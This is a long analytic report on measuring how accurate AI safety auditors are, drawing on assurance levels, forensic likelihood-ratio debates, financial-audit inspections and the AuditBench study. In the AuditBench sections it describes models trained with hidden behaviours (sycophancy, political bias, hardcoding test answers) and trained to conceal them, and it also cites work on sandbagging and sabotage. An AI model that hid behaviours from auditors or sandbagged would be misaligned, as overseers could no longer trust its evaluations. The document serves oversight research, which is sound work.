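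They proposed getting the starting probabilities from a panel of language models playing experts, and repeated the procedure ten times to see how much the answers varied. Repetition can show that the figures are reproducible, but a panel can be consistently wrong. They still found the exercise worthwhile because looking for numbers exposes weak points in the argument. That seems right, and it is a better reason for doing the calculation than the final percentage.

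### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading the audit itself. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) adapt a practice from other industries, where auditors offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. A level expresses how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, so an auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

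| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inside of models, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rule |
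| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

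Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are much less likely to find fraud. An AAL-1 auditor could miss a gap between what a company's documents describe and what its staff do. An AAL-2 auditor should catch that in the areas examined, but could still miss a hidden training run. An AAL-3 auditor should uncover most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues say that when the stakes are very high, someone who believes the company would take any opportunity to cheat wouldn't rely on AAL-3. They designed AAL-4 for such sceptics, including governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

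They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The auditor must know that nothing important is missing, but someone could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick and leave little trace. These changes can also happen almost instantly, so without reliable continuous monitoring the auditor can't tell whether a conclusion still holds. The auditor also needs the information that the company has most reason to protect. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a company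 prove a statement about its private systems without revealing anything else, but they still take too much computing power to use at this scale. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon.

At a higher level, the auditor makes fewer mistakes about the safeguard and also examines more of the company, which brings the tested condition closer to the standard. The illustrative calculation treats these two improvements separately. Cutting the false pass rate from 0.40 to 0.05 would raise the illustrative posterior from 0.71 to 0.81. Broadening the test so that only 10% of deficient developers meet it, rather than 30%, would instead raise it to 0.75. Doing both would raise it to 0.91. A regulator who knows only that an audit moved up a level can't tell which of these improvements the audit includes.

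### Grading independence by the weakest link

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade something narrower, the independence of an audit of an AI agent. They give it three scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the audited system share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model family, tools and hosting | The system itself |
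| 1 | Another team in the same company | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider of the records |
| 2 | A separate firm that the company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates a record before anyone has signed it |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No component that learned from data | Someone who can break into the secure hardware |

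The second score concerns AI auditors. A human who repeats a check by hand shares none of these components, although a person and a machine may miss the same difficult fault. If a company won't disclose which models and tools it uses, this score can't exceed 1.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the developer's model to read the developer's account of events, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, and the grade is 0. The argument for this rule is that a developer seeking an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor under the developer's control will sign anything, one with the same blind spots as the developer will miss the same faults, and altered records can support any story. An average would let a strong score hide a weak one. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model, the average overrated the audit in 92% of the 64 possible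 combinations of scores, compared with 27% for the minimum.

They acknowledge that the rule works as intended only if a 2 on one scale is about as good as a 2 on another, and that nothing ensures this. In their model, an internal team with scores of 1, 3 and 3 does better in the worst case than an outside firm with 2, 2 and 2, although the team has the lower grade. They therefore call the grade a summary and want auditors to publish all three scores.

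The scores also don't cover completeness. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a firm that checked public web addresses and found that 74 of its readings had stopped at exactly the largest file size its software could read. Signatures could prove that nobody had altered those readings, but each reading might describe only the beginning of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to list separately what each record covers and what it leaves out.

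### One likelihood ratio or a range

Forensic scientists have long argued about whether an expert should report one likelihood ratio or a range. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues defend the single value in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which a choice between lottery tickets can measure. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if it rains tomorrow, and another pays 100 with a known probability. Your probability of rain is the known probability at which you don't care which ticket you get. It has to be one number, because two numbers would express two different beliefs. Measurements vary, and a scientist can estimate how common something is in a population, but for Taroni and colleagues the likelihood ratio is what the scientist believes given all of that, not a fact of nature to be estimated.

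Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, argue that an expert can always state a coherent belief, even without data, and that the court should supply the prior. But Martire, Edmond and colleagues (2017), in *On the likelihood of 'encapsulating all uncertainty'*, point out that experts who assign personal probabilities are subject to all the frailties of human memory, perception and judgement. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) accepts likelihood ratios as the best way to evaluate forensic evidence but disagrees with Taroni and colleagues about how to treat the uncertainty in them. Taroni and colleagues replied in *Rejoinder* (2016) that comparing a belief with a known chance describes precisely what people mean when they say they are uncertain.

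Lund and Iyer (2017) raised a different objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They argued that Bayes' rule tells jurors to use their own likelihood ratios, and that nothing in the theory lets them substitute an expert's. If an expert offers a figure anyway, jurors need to know how much it depends on the expert's choices. Lund and Iyer proposed that experts order sets of assumptions from loosest to strictest and show the range of likelihood ratios that each set allows.

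The first example is a textbook case in which glass fragments from a suspect may match a broken window. The usual calculation assumes that measurements from a single window follow a normal distribution. Many other distributions also fitted the data, and the likelihood ratio changed substantially depending on which one was used. The second example used 100,000 pairs of simulated fingerprints from different fingers, none of which scored above 36 for similarity. For a score of 37 or 38, the data gave a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit.

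In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, a group of forensic scientists and statisticians (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reply that Lund and Iyer are attacking a practice that nobody recommends. They agree that jurors must reach their own likelihood ratio, and they treat the expert's figure as advice that the court can accept, change or reject after cross-examination. They say that there is no true value for a range to contain, that experts already explain how their choices affect the result, and that the order of magnitude is usually what matters. They also fear that courts will misuse the criticism, and note that someone cited it in an Australian case within 11 days of its publication.

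Both sides want experts to disclose their assumptions, so they disagree less than it seems. For AI audits, Taroni and colleagues are right that a regulator facing one decision can work with a single likelihood ratio, because only the average of the possible false pass rates affects the weight of a single report. But that ratio isn't enough once the same auditor reports again, because a second pass is weaker evidence when the auditor may be either strict or lax than when the false pass rate is known. A regulator who received only the first likelihood ratio couldn't tell which case applied.

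Gittelson and colleagues' reply is also less convincing for audits than for courts. Nobody cross-examines an auditor before a regulator reads the report, and an order of magnitude is too coarse when the illustrative pass multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Taylor and Balding allow in *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?* that error rates can be useful when experts claim to identify the source of a trace rather than give a likelihood ratio. A plain pass is a similarly definite claim, so even by their distinction it makes sense to ask how often passes are wrong.

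### What a grade leaves out

A regulator who acts on a grade necessarily implies a probability. Suppose the rule is to license every developer that passes an AAL-2 audit, and the auditor has the illustrative error rates. After a pass, a prior of 0.90 rises to 0.94 and a prior of 0.30 rises to 0.41. The regulator licenses both developers. An official who would never license a developer with a stated probability of 0.41 therefore licenses the second one, because the grade shows neither the prior nor the error rates.

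Grades also can't go into Bayes' rule, because nobody can multiply prior odds by "moderate assurance". Lund and Iyer make the same point about the verbal scales, with terms such as "moderate support", that some forensic laboratories use in place of numbers.

Other people can check grades. An official can find out whether the auditor spent three weeks or six months at the company, which staff they interviewed, who paid the auditor and whether anyone signed the logs. If somebody made up a false pass rate of 0.40, no document could show that it was wrong. This is a strong practical argument for grades, particularly while there are no measured rates to publish instead. However, the official would be checking the conditions of the audit and not its accuracy, since an auditor could spend six months at the company and still miss a problem.

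### From a grade to a range of false pass rates

The obvious solution is to publish a range of false pass rates for each grade. The grade descriptions alone are enough to set part of each range, because Brundage and colleagues list what each level can't detect. If an AAL-2 auditor can't detect careful deception, the false pass rate can't be lower than the share of broken safeguards that developers carefully hide. If, for illustration, that share is one in five and the auditor misses a quarter of the rest, the false pass rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.40. Even if the auditor found every fault that wasn't carefully hidden, the rate would be 0.20, and a pass would raise the probability that the developer meets the standard to no more than 0.76.

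Ghanem and Al-Bander's model can give a range for each of their grades. They imagine an AI agent that checks a company's purchases, and calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. The figures below are for the kind of fault, out of four, that each audit detects least often. The false pass rate is 1 minus the detection rate, and the last column shows the result of using it in the illustrative example with the other inputs unchanged.

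| Independence grade | Faults found and reported in the model | Implied false pass rate | Illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 10% | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| 1 | 0% to 52% | 0.48 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| 2 | 46% to 86% | 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.78 |

The lowest values are slightly below the prior of 0.60 because a pass is slight evidence against the developer when the auditor passes every broken safeguard and wrongly fails 5% of working ones. Grade 1 is so broad that a regulator learns little from it. An audit at that grade might be worthless, or slightly better than the weakest audit at grade 2.

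These ranges are not suitable for a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs themselves, assuming for example that an internal team reports only 60% of the faults it finds. Their model includes the AI reviewer but leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors would find for themselves. Grade 3 has a single figure because only one combination of scores earns it, not because the estimate is more precise. The table is useful as a template to fill in with measurements.

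To estimate the error rates for each grade, researchers would have to plant known faults in test systems, give the systems to auditors working at that grade, and count the wrong passes separately for each kind of fault. They would need to deliberately hide some of the faults, and include some sound systems to measure how often auditors pass them. Several auditors should work at each grade, because if their results differ widely, the grade is a poor guide to any one auditor. Lund and Iyer warn that choosing test cases requires judgement, so the researchers would have to explain why their planted faults resemble real ones.

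Testing an auditor on only a few safeguards would leave a wide range. Suppose an auditor passes 8 of 20 broken safeguards. The 95% confidence interval for its false pass rate is then 0.19 to 0.64, so after a pass, the probability that the developer meets the standard is between 0.66 and 0.77. If the auditor instead passes 40 of 100 broken safeguards, the interval narrows to 0.30 to 0.50, and the probability to between 0.69 and 0.74.

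An auditor who passes none of the 20 could still have a false pass rate of about 0.14, since an auditor with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. The rate could also be zero, so there is no upper limit on how strongly a pass favours the safeguard, as with the highest fingerprint scores. But because the test of the developer is limited, the illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard stays between 0.78 and 0.83 for any false pass rate from zero to 0.14.

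## Whether auditors' accuracy can be measured

Measuring how often an auditor is wrong requires knowing the right answers. Researchers can know them in advance by planting faults in a test system. A regulator could also have a second team repeat some audits, wait for incidents that expose a wrong pass, or inspect the auditor's files. Planted faults come closest to giving the true and false pass rates, but the main test of this kind so far measures how often an investigator finds a planted fault, not how often the investigator would raise a false alarm.

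### AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 language models with planted faults, described in *AuditBench*. Earlier projects had offered only a handful. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The main results all come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

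The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They taught the model the behaviour through either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test, and in most settings it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each of 13 settings, or 896 runs per setting.

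With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write the openings of many different documents, which the model under test then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Without the helper, the same technique did no better than chat, largely because the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Another tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. A regulator therefore can't infer an auditor's accuracy from the quality of its tools.

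The agent's success depended as much on how the model was trained as on which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easier group, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the harder one.

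AuditBench contains no clean models, and the agent is told that there is a planted behaviour to find. An agent that would raise ten suspicions about any model, sound or not, could still score well. The results therefore don't give a true pass rate. They also don't give an exact false pass rate, because an agent that missed the planted behaviour could still report other suspicions, and a real auditor might have failed the model on those grounds. If the auditor fails every model whose planted behaviour it identifies, the best tool's results imply a false pass rate of at most 0.42.

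That is close to the illustrative 0.40, but only by coincidence. With a false pass rate of 0.42 and the other illustrative inputs unchanged, a pass would raise the probability that the developer meets the standard from 0.60 to 0.71. This result also depends on the true pass rate, which is missing. If false suspicions led the auditor to pass only half of working safeguards, instead of 95%, a pass would raise the probability to only 0.63.

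Adding clean models is difficult because a model can have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from an early round of tests and found that in about a fifth of them, the model had finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. Almost all of these models had received the stronger training against confession. An error in the training data had caused the problem, so the researchers corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If one of the faulty models had served as a clean control, an agent that reported the problem would have counted as wrong.

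### Tests of human auditors

Before AuditBench, researchers tested human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of four human teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and all four examined the same fault. The organisers couldn't repeat the game with the same people because they already knew the answer. This is one reason later researchers turned to AI agents.

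*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reported that human auditors' probability judgements distinguished flawed work from sound work little better than chance. If an auditor does no better than chance, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a regulator's mind.

### Planted faults and real ones

An auditor's score on planted faults may not carry over to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too easy to audit. They trained each behaviour in deliberately and narrowly, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. The agent also knew that there was something to find, which gave it a reason to keep looking that a real auditor lacks. However, a stronger agent would probably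 have found more.

The large differences between training methods make this a serious objection. The success rate can fall from 51% to 22% when the same people plant the same behaviours in a different way, so no one can assume that it will hold for faults that nobody planted. AuditBench also covers only models, so it can't show whether an auditor would notice that nobody answers a monitor's alarms at night.

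Reusing real faults is part of the answer. Developers regularly find and fix problems in their own systems, and they could give the broken version to an auditor who hasn't heard about the problem. The early AuditBench models invented user replies, and that fault would have made a good test of this kind. Staff could also recreate a past lapse in procedure by leaving an alarm unanswered during a drill. This method still leaves out faults that nobody has found, which may be the hardest to detect.

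Even unrealistic tests can rule out bad auditors. An auditor who misses half of the easy planted faults is unlikely to do better on subtle ones, so a poor score is strong evidence against the auditor, while a good score is weaker evidence in the auditor's favour. Regulators can therefore treat the false pass rate on planted faults as a likely minimum for the rate in real audits, unless they have reason to think the planted faults were unusually hard.

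### How many tests are enough

Suppose an auditor finds every planted fault in a series of tests. If the auditor's false pass rate is *f* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a wrong pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, there must be no more than a 5% chance that an auditor with a rate of 5% would do so well:

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4

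The auditor therefore needs 59 tests without a miss. A single miss raises the number to 93.

| False pass rate to rule out | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

In the illustrative example, if the false pass rate were 5%, a pass would raise the probability that the developer meets the standard to 0.81. Another 240 perfect tests would lower the limit on the false pass rate to 1%, but the probability would rise only to 0.82, because the safeguard is limited evidence about the developer. For this auditor and safeguard, 59 tests would therefore be enough.

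An auditor who misses only 1% of faults has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 faults in a test. A regulator that accredits only auditors with perfect scores would therefore reject nearly half of the auditors this good. It is better to fix the number of tests in advance and publish the range of miss rates consistent with the result, whatever the score.

The tests must also involve different faults. AuditBench has 896 runs per setting, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and 16 runs on the same model mostly repeat one test. If an auditor found all 14 behaviours, and each counted as one independent test, its false pass rate could still be as high as 19%.

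Testing human auditors this thoroughly would be expensive. If each test cost $300,000, the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for an AAL-1 audit, 59 tests of one auditor would cost about $18 million. Shorter exercises on a single safeguard would cost much less. The regulator would also need sound systems to measure the true pass rate, and 59 correct passes in a row would show that this rate is at least 95%.

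### What repeat audits can reveal

If two auditors disagree about whether a safeguard works, one of them must be wrong, but neither the disagreement alone nor their overall pattern of agreement shows which. Suppose two auditors with the illustrative error rates independently check many safeguards, 69% of which work. They would both pass 67% of the safeguards, both fail 11%, and disagree about the rest.

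Two auditors with quite different error rates from the usual illustrative auditor could produce exactly the same pattern. The percentages would be identical if 90% of the safeguards worked and each auditor wrongly failed 14% of the working ones but never passed a broken one. A pass from either of these auditors would prove that the safeguard works, while a pass from the illustrative auditor is fairly weak evidence. The pattern supplies only two independent numbers, which are too few to determine the true pass rate, the false pass rate and the share of safeguards that work.

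A third independent auditor with the same error rates would supply the missing number. This works only if the auditors share no blind spot, because three passes that miss the same fault look just like three correct ones.

Repeat audits are more useful when the second team is so much more thorough than the first that its answer can be treated as correct. Researchers took this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they sent teams to re-measure pollution that auditors had reported. The second team should recheck a random sample of fails as well as passes, because the false pass rate is the share of all broken safeguards that the auditor passed. Of the illustrative auditor's 7,795 passes, 1,240 (16%) are for broken safeguards, as are 1,860 of its 2,205 fails. It therefore passed 1,240 of 3,100 broken safeguards, a false pass rate of 0.40.

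### Rare disasters

Waiting for accidents to expose bad auditors would take too long. Suppose, with new illustrative figures, that an auditor checks 20 safeguards a year and that each broken safeguard that passes has a 1% chance of causing a public incident within the year. With the usual error rates, the auditor wrongly passes about 2.5 safeguards a year, so an incident would expose a mistake about once every 40 years. An auditor with a false pass rate of 0.05 would be exposed this way about once every 320 years. Ten years without an incident would be only about 1.2 times as likely with the better auditor as with the worse one.

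An auditor who assesses a single safeguard makes a narrower claim than one who predicts catastrophes, and people can check it much sooner. For example, a monitor may fail in a drill, or an agent may get past it without doing any harm. The incident reports that California already requires could also reveal faults in safeguards that had recently passed an audit. Critics can still fairly conclude that no auditor will ever have a meaningful record of predicting catastrophes.

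Auditors can make their accuracy easier to measure by including many specific claims in each report. If a report lists 30 claims that someone can check within a year, the regulator has 30 chances to find a mistake instead of one, although a single oversight could cause several mistakes. A good record on common faults gives the regulator some basis for choosing between auditors, but it doesn't guarantee that an auditor would notice the rare fault that leads to a disaster.

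### Inspecting the auditor's files

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of financial auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read part of the file on each, and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest results for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026:

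| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Audits without enough evidence | Deficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 3 | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 64 | 3 | 5% |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| All six | 312 | 39 | 13% |

The rates can be much higher elsewhere. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

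A deficient audit can still reach the right opinion. An auditor who never checked whether the stock in a warehouse existed may still have approved accurate accounts. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were accurate because, as the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains, they have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to its managers or books. An audit in which inspectors find no deficiency can also end in a wrong opinion, since they read only part of the file.

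The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of the 312 inspected audits led to a restatement, a correction to the company's published accounts. The center represents the audit profession, but its figure agrees with the inspection reports. The company was a client of BDO, and the PCAOB (2026) says BDO had to revise its audit opinion.

Even so, the count leaves out at least one wrong opinion. Inspectors criticised PwC for failing to notice that a client had misclassified some of its debt. The client later corrected its accounts, and PwC revised its opinion. But the PCAOB (2026) lists no incorrect opinions for PwC, because it counts only corrections that result from an inspection, and this client had found the error independently.

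The false pass rate should be calculated using only the companies whose accounts were seriously wrong when the auditor arrived. Most of the 312 companies probably had no serious errors, so neither 1 in 312 nor 2 in 312 is a false pass rate. Suppose ten companies had such errors, and the auditors made eight of them correct their accounts before publication. The false pass rate would be 2 in 10. If only two companies had such errors, the auditors missed both and the rate would be 100%. The inspection reports don't record how many errors the auditors caught.

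The way inspectors choose audits also distorts the figures. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, inspectors chose 48 because of their risks and 12 at random, and all three deficient audits were among the 48. The PCAOB warns that its selection isn't a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between firms or years.

Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. The combined rate for the four largest firms was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and 26% in 2022 and 2023. It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

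The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that inspections may have become more lenient instead. By its calculation, chance alone would produce so large a fall in the deficiency rate from 2024 to 2025 only about once in 14,000 times. It also notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the article suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that some may have persuaded the board to drop them. The published rates can't rule this out, because a falling deficiency rate could mean either that auditors have improved or that inspectors are missing more.

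Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could check whether an auditor ran the tests it reported and whether it tested the version of the system in use. This would probably reduce mistakes. To measure how often auditors make mistakes, its inspectors would also need access to the developer so they could retest some of the safeguards themselves.

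### Average accuracy and the case at hand

More testing is necessary, but even perfectly measured rates wouldn't settle how likely a particular report is to be right. In *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, the forensic scientist Biedermann argues that tests measure how well a source performs over many cases, while the accuracy of one report also depends on other things. He warns that a report from a more reliable source isn't always more likely to be true.

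In the illustrative example, a pass from the usual auditor, whose false pass rate is 0.40, raises the probability that the safeguard works from 0.69 to 0.84. A better auditor, with a rate of 0.20, might pass a safeguard that had only a 0.30 probability of working beforehand. That pass raises the probability to 0.67. The better auditor's pass is less likely to be right because the safeguard it examined was less likely to work to begin with.

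Bayes' rule already deals with this part of the objection, because the regulator's prior covers how promising the safeguard was.

It is harder to know whether the measured rates apply to a particular case. Suppose the auditor passes 10% of safeguards with software faults and 70% of those that fail because staff don't follow procedure. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, the auditor passes 40% of faulty safeguards overall. But if this developer's software is sound and the regulator is worried about its staff, the relevant rate is 70%, and a pass raises the probability that the developer meets the standard to only 0.64. If the regulator is worried about the software, a pass raises it to 0.79.

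Real differences between behaviours can be just as large. With ordinary chat, the agent in AuditBench identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but models that defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. The overall success rate of 35.5% is far too low for the first behaviour and somewhat too high for the second.

Regulators can measure the rates separately for each kind of fault, but then each group has fewer tests. Showing that the false pass rate is below 5% for each of five kinds of fault would take 295 tests without a miss, instead of 59 for a single overall rate. With a limited budget, it makes sense to separate only the kinds of fault that auditors find much easier or harder to detect than the rest, and to state when a case is unlike anything the auditor has been tested on.

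## How access, scope and age change what a pass is worth

If an auditor's error rates haven't been measured, a regulator can still find out what the auditor saw, how much of the developer's work they checked, and when. These facts show which mistakes the auditor had little chance of avoiding, though they don't provide a false pass rate.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into how deeply an auditor can examine the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Audits of a whole company also need access to its people. Each kind of access helps to prevent a different sort of wrong pass:

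| Access | What the auditor can do with it | Wrong pass it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Test exactly what customers use | The company supplied a safer version for testing |
| Fuller queries, including unreleased versions, versions without safety filters, and the model's written reasoning | Distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses to | A filter hid a dangerous ability |
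| Model internals, meaning the model's weights and the values it computes as it works | Look for faults that ordinary questions don't bring out, or retrain the model to expose them | The fault appears only in rare conditions |
| Training data, test records and deployment settings | Choose better tests and check the company's own results | The company reported only its favourable results |
| Staff, incident reports and records of decisions | Compare written policy with actual practice | Nobody follows the procedure |

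Better access can also prevent wrong fails. An auditor who knows how the company has set up its tools is less likely to mistake a broken test for a broken safeguard, and one with enough time can repeat a surprising result. Auditors often have too little time. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones.

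An auditor needs access that suits the condition being tested. In the illustrative example, an auditor with complete access to the model still couldn't discover that night staff ignore the monitor's alarms. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

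### Whether deeper access finds more faults

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading companies' models mostly had black-box access, which means they sent queries and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this wasn't enough. A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

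Black-box access allows only four of the 14 evaluation techniques that Casper and colleagues list. Most of the others need either white-box access, which lets the auditor examine the model's internals, or background information such as source code and training data. A company can run the auditor's analyses on its own computers, which gives the auditor nearly all the benefits of white-box access without letting them copy the model.

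*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is an advantage over reading documents, but the argument is weaker now that models can sometimes recognise a test.

Newer evidence for deeper access is mixed. In AuditBench, the collection of models with planted faults, the most successful tools used only queries. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their AI auditor five tools that read or altered a model's internals. On the models easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

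The auditing agent often had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tests, and a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable topics pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Extra material can also lead an auditor to investigate less on its own. Agents that read summaries from an automated testing tool questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them.

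Both findings can be true, because access limits what an auditor can find and skill determines how much of that the auditor does find. Faults out of reach limit the auditor in the same way as a blind spot. If, for illustration, queries can't reveal a quarter of faults and the auditor misses a fifth of the rest, the false pass rate is the usual 0.40. If access to internals cuts the share out of reach to 0.05, but the auditor misses 37% of the faults within reach because the data are unfamiliar, the rate is still 0.40. If the auditor learns to use the new access well and again misses only a fifth of the faults within reach, the rate falls to 0.24. A pass then raises the illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard to 0.75, instead of 0.71.

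Casper and colleagues' argument concerns which faults an auditor can reach, whereas AuditBench measures the combined result for one small AI agent on one set of faults. Other faults may be harder to find by questioning the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Methods that used the models' internals looked promising, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that researchers tried several of them only after learning which models were sandbagging. The exercise had only one team of auditors, so it can't give a detection rate. A regulator should therefore give a pass less weight when the auditor had shallow access, but shouldn't take deep access as proof that the auditor is accurate.

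### Checking only part of a system

Few auditors can check everything. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much confidence a reader should have in a whole object after a random sample of its parts has passed.

Suppose an object has 10 parts, and either all of them are sound or exactly two are defective. A checker examines five at random and never makes a mistake. A defective object passes only if both defects are among the five unchecked parts. The chance is 5/10 for the first defect and then 4/9 for the other, or 0.22 for both. In general, if *n* is the number of parts, *d* the number of defects and *b* the number of checks, a defective object passes with probability

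*q* = C(*n* − *d*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. A sound object always passes. With a prior *p* that the object is sound, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | pass) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

Suppose an object with 10 parts is equally likely to have no defective parts or two. If an auditor checks five parts and all pass, the probability that the object has no defects rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.22), or 0.82. If the object has 80 parts instead, the same five checks raise the probability only to 0.53.

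| Parts | Parts checked | Chance that an object with two defects passes | Probability that the object is sound after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 53 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

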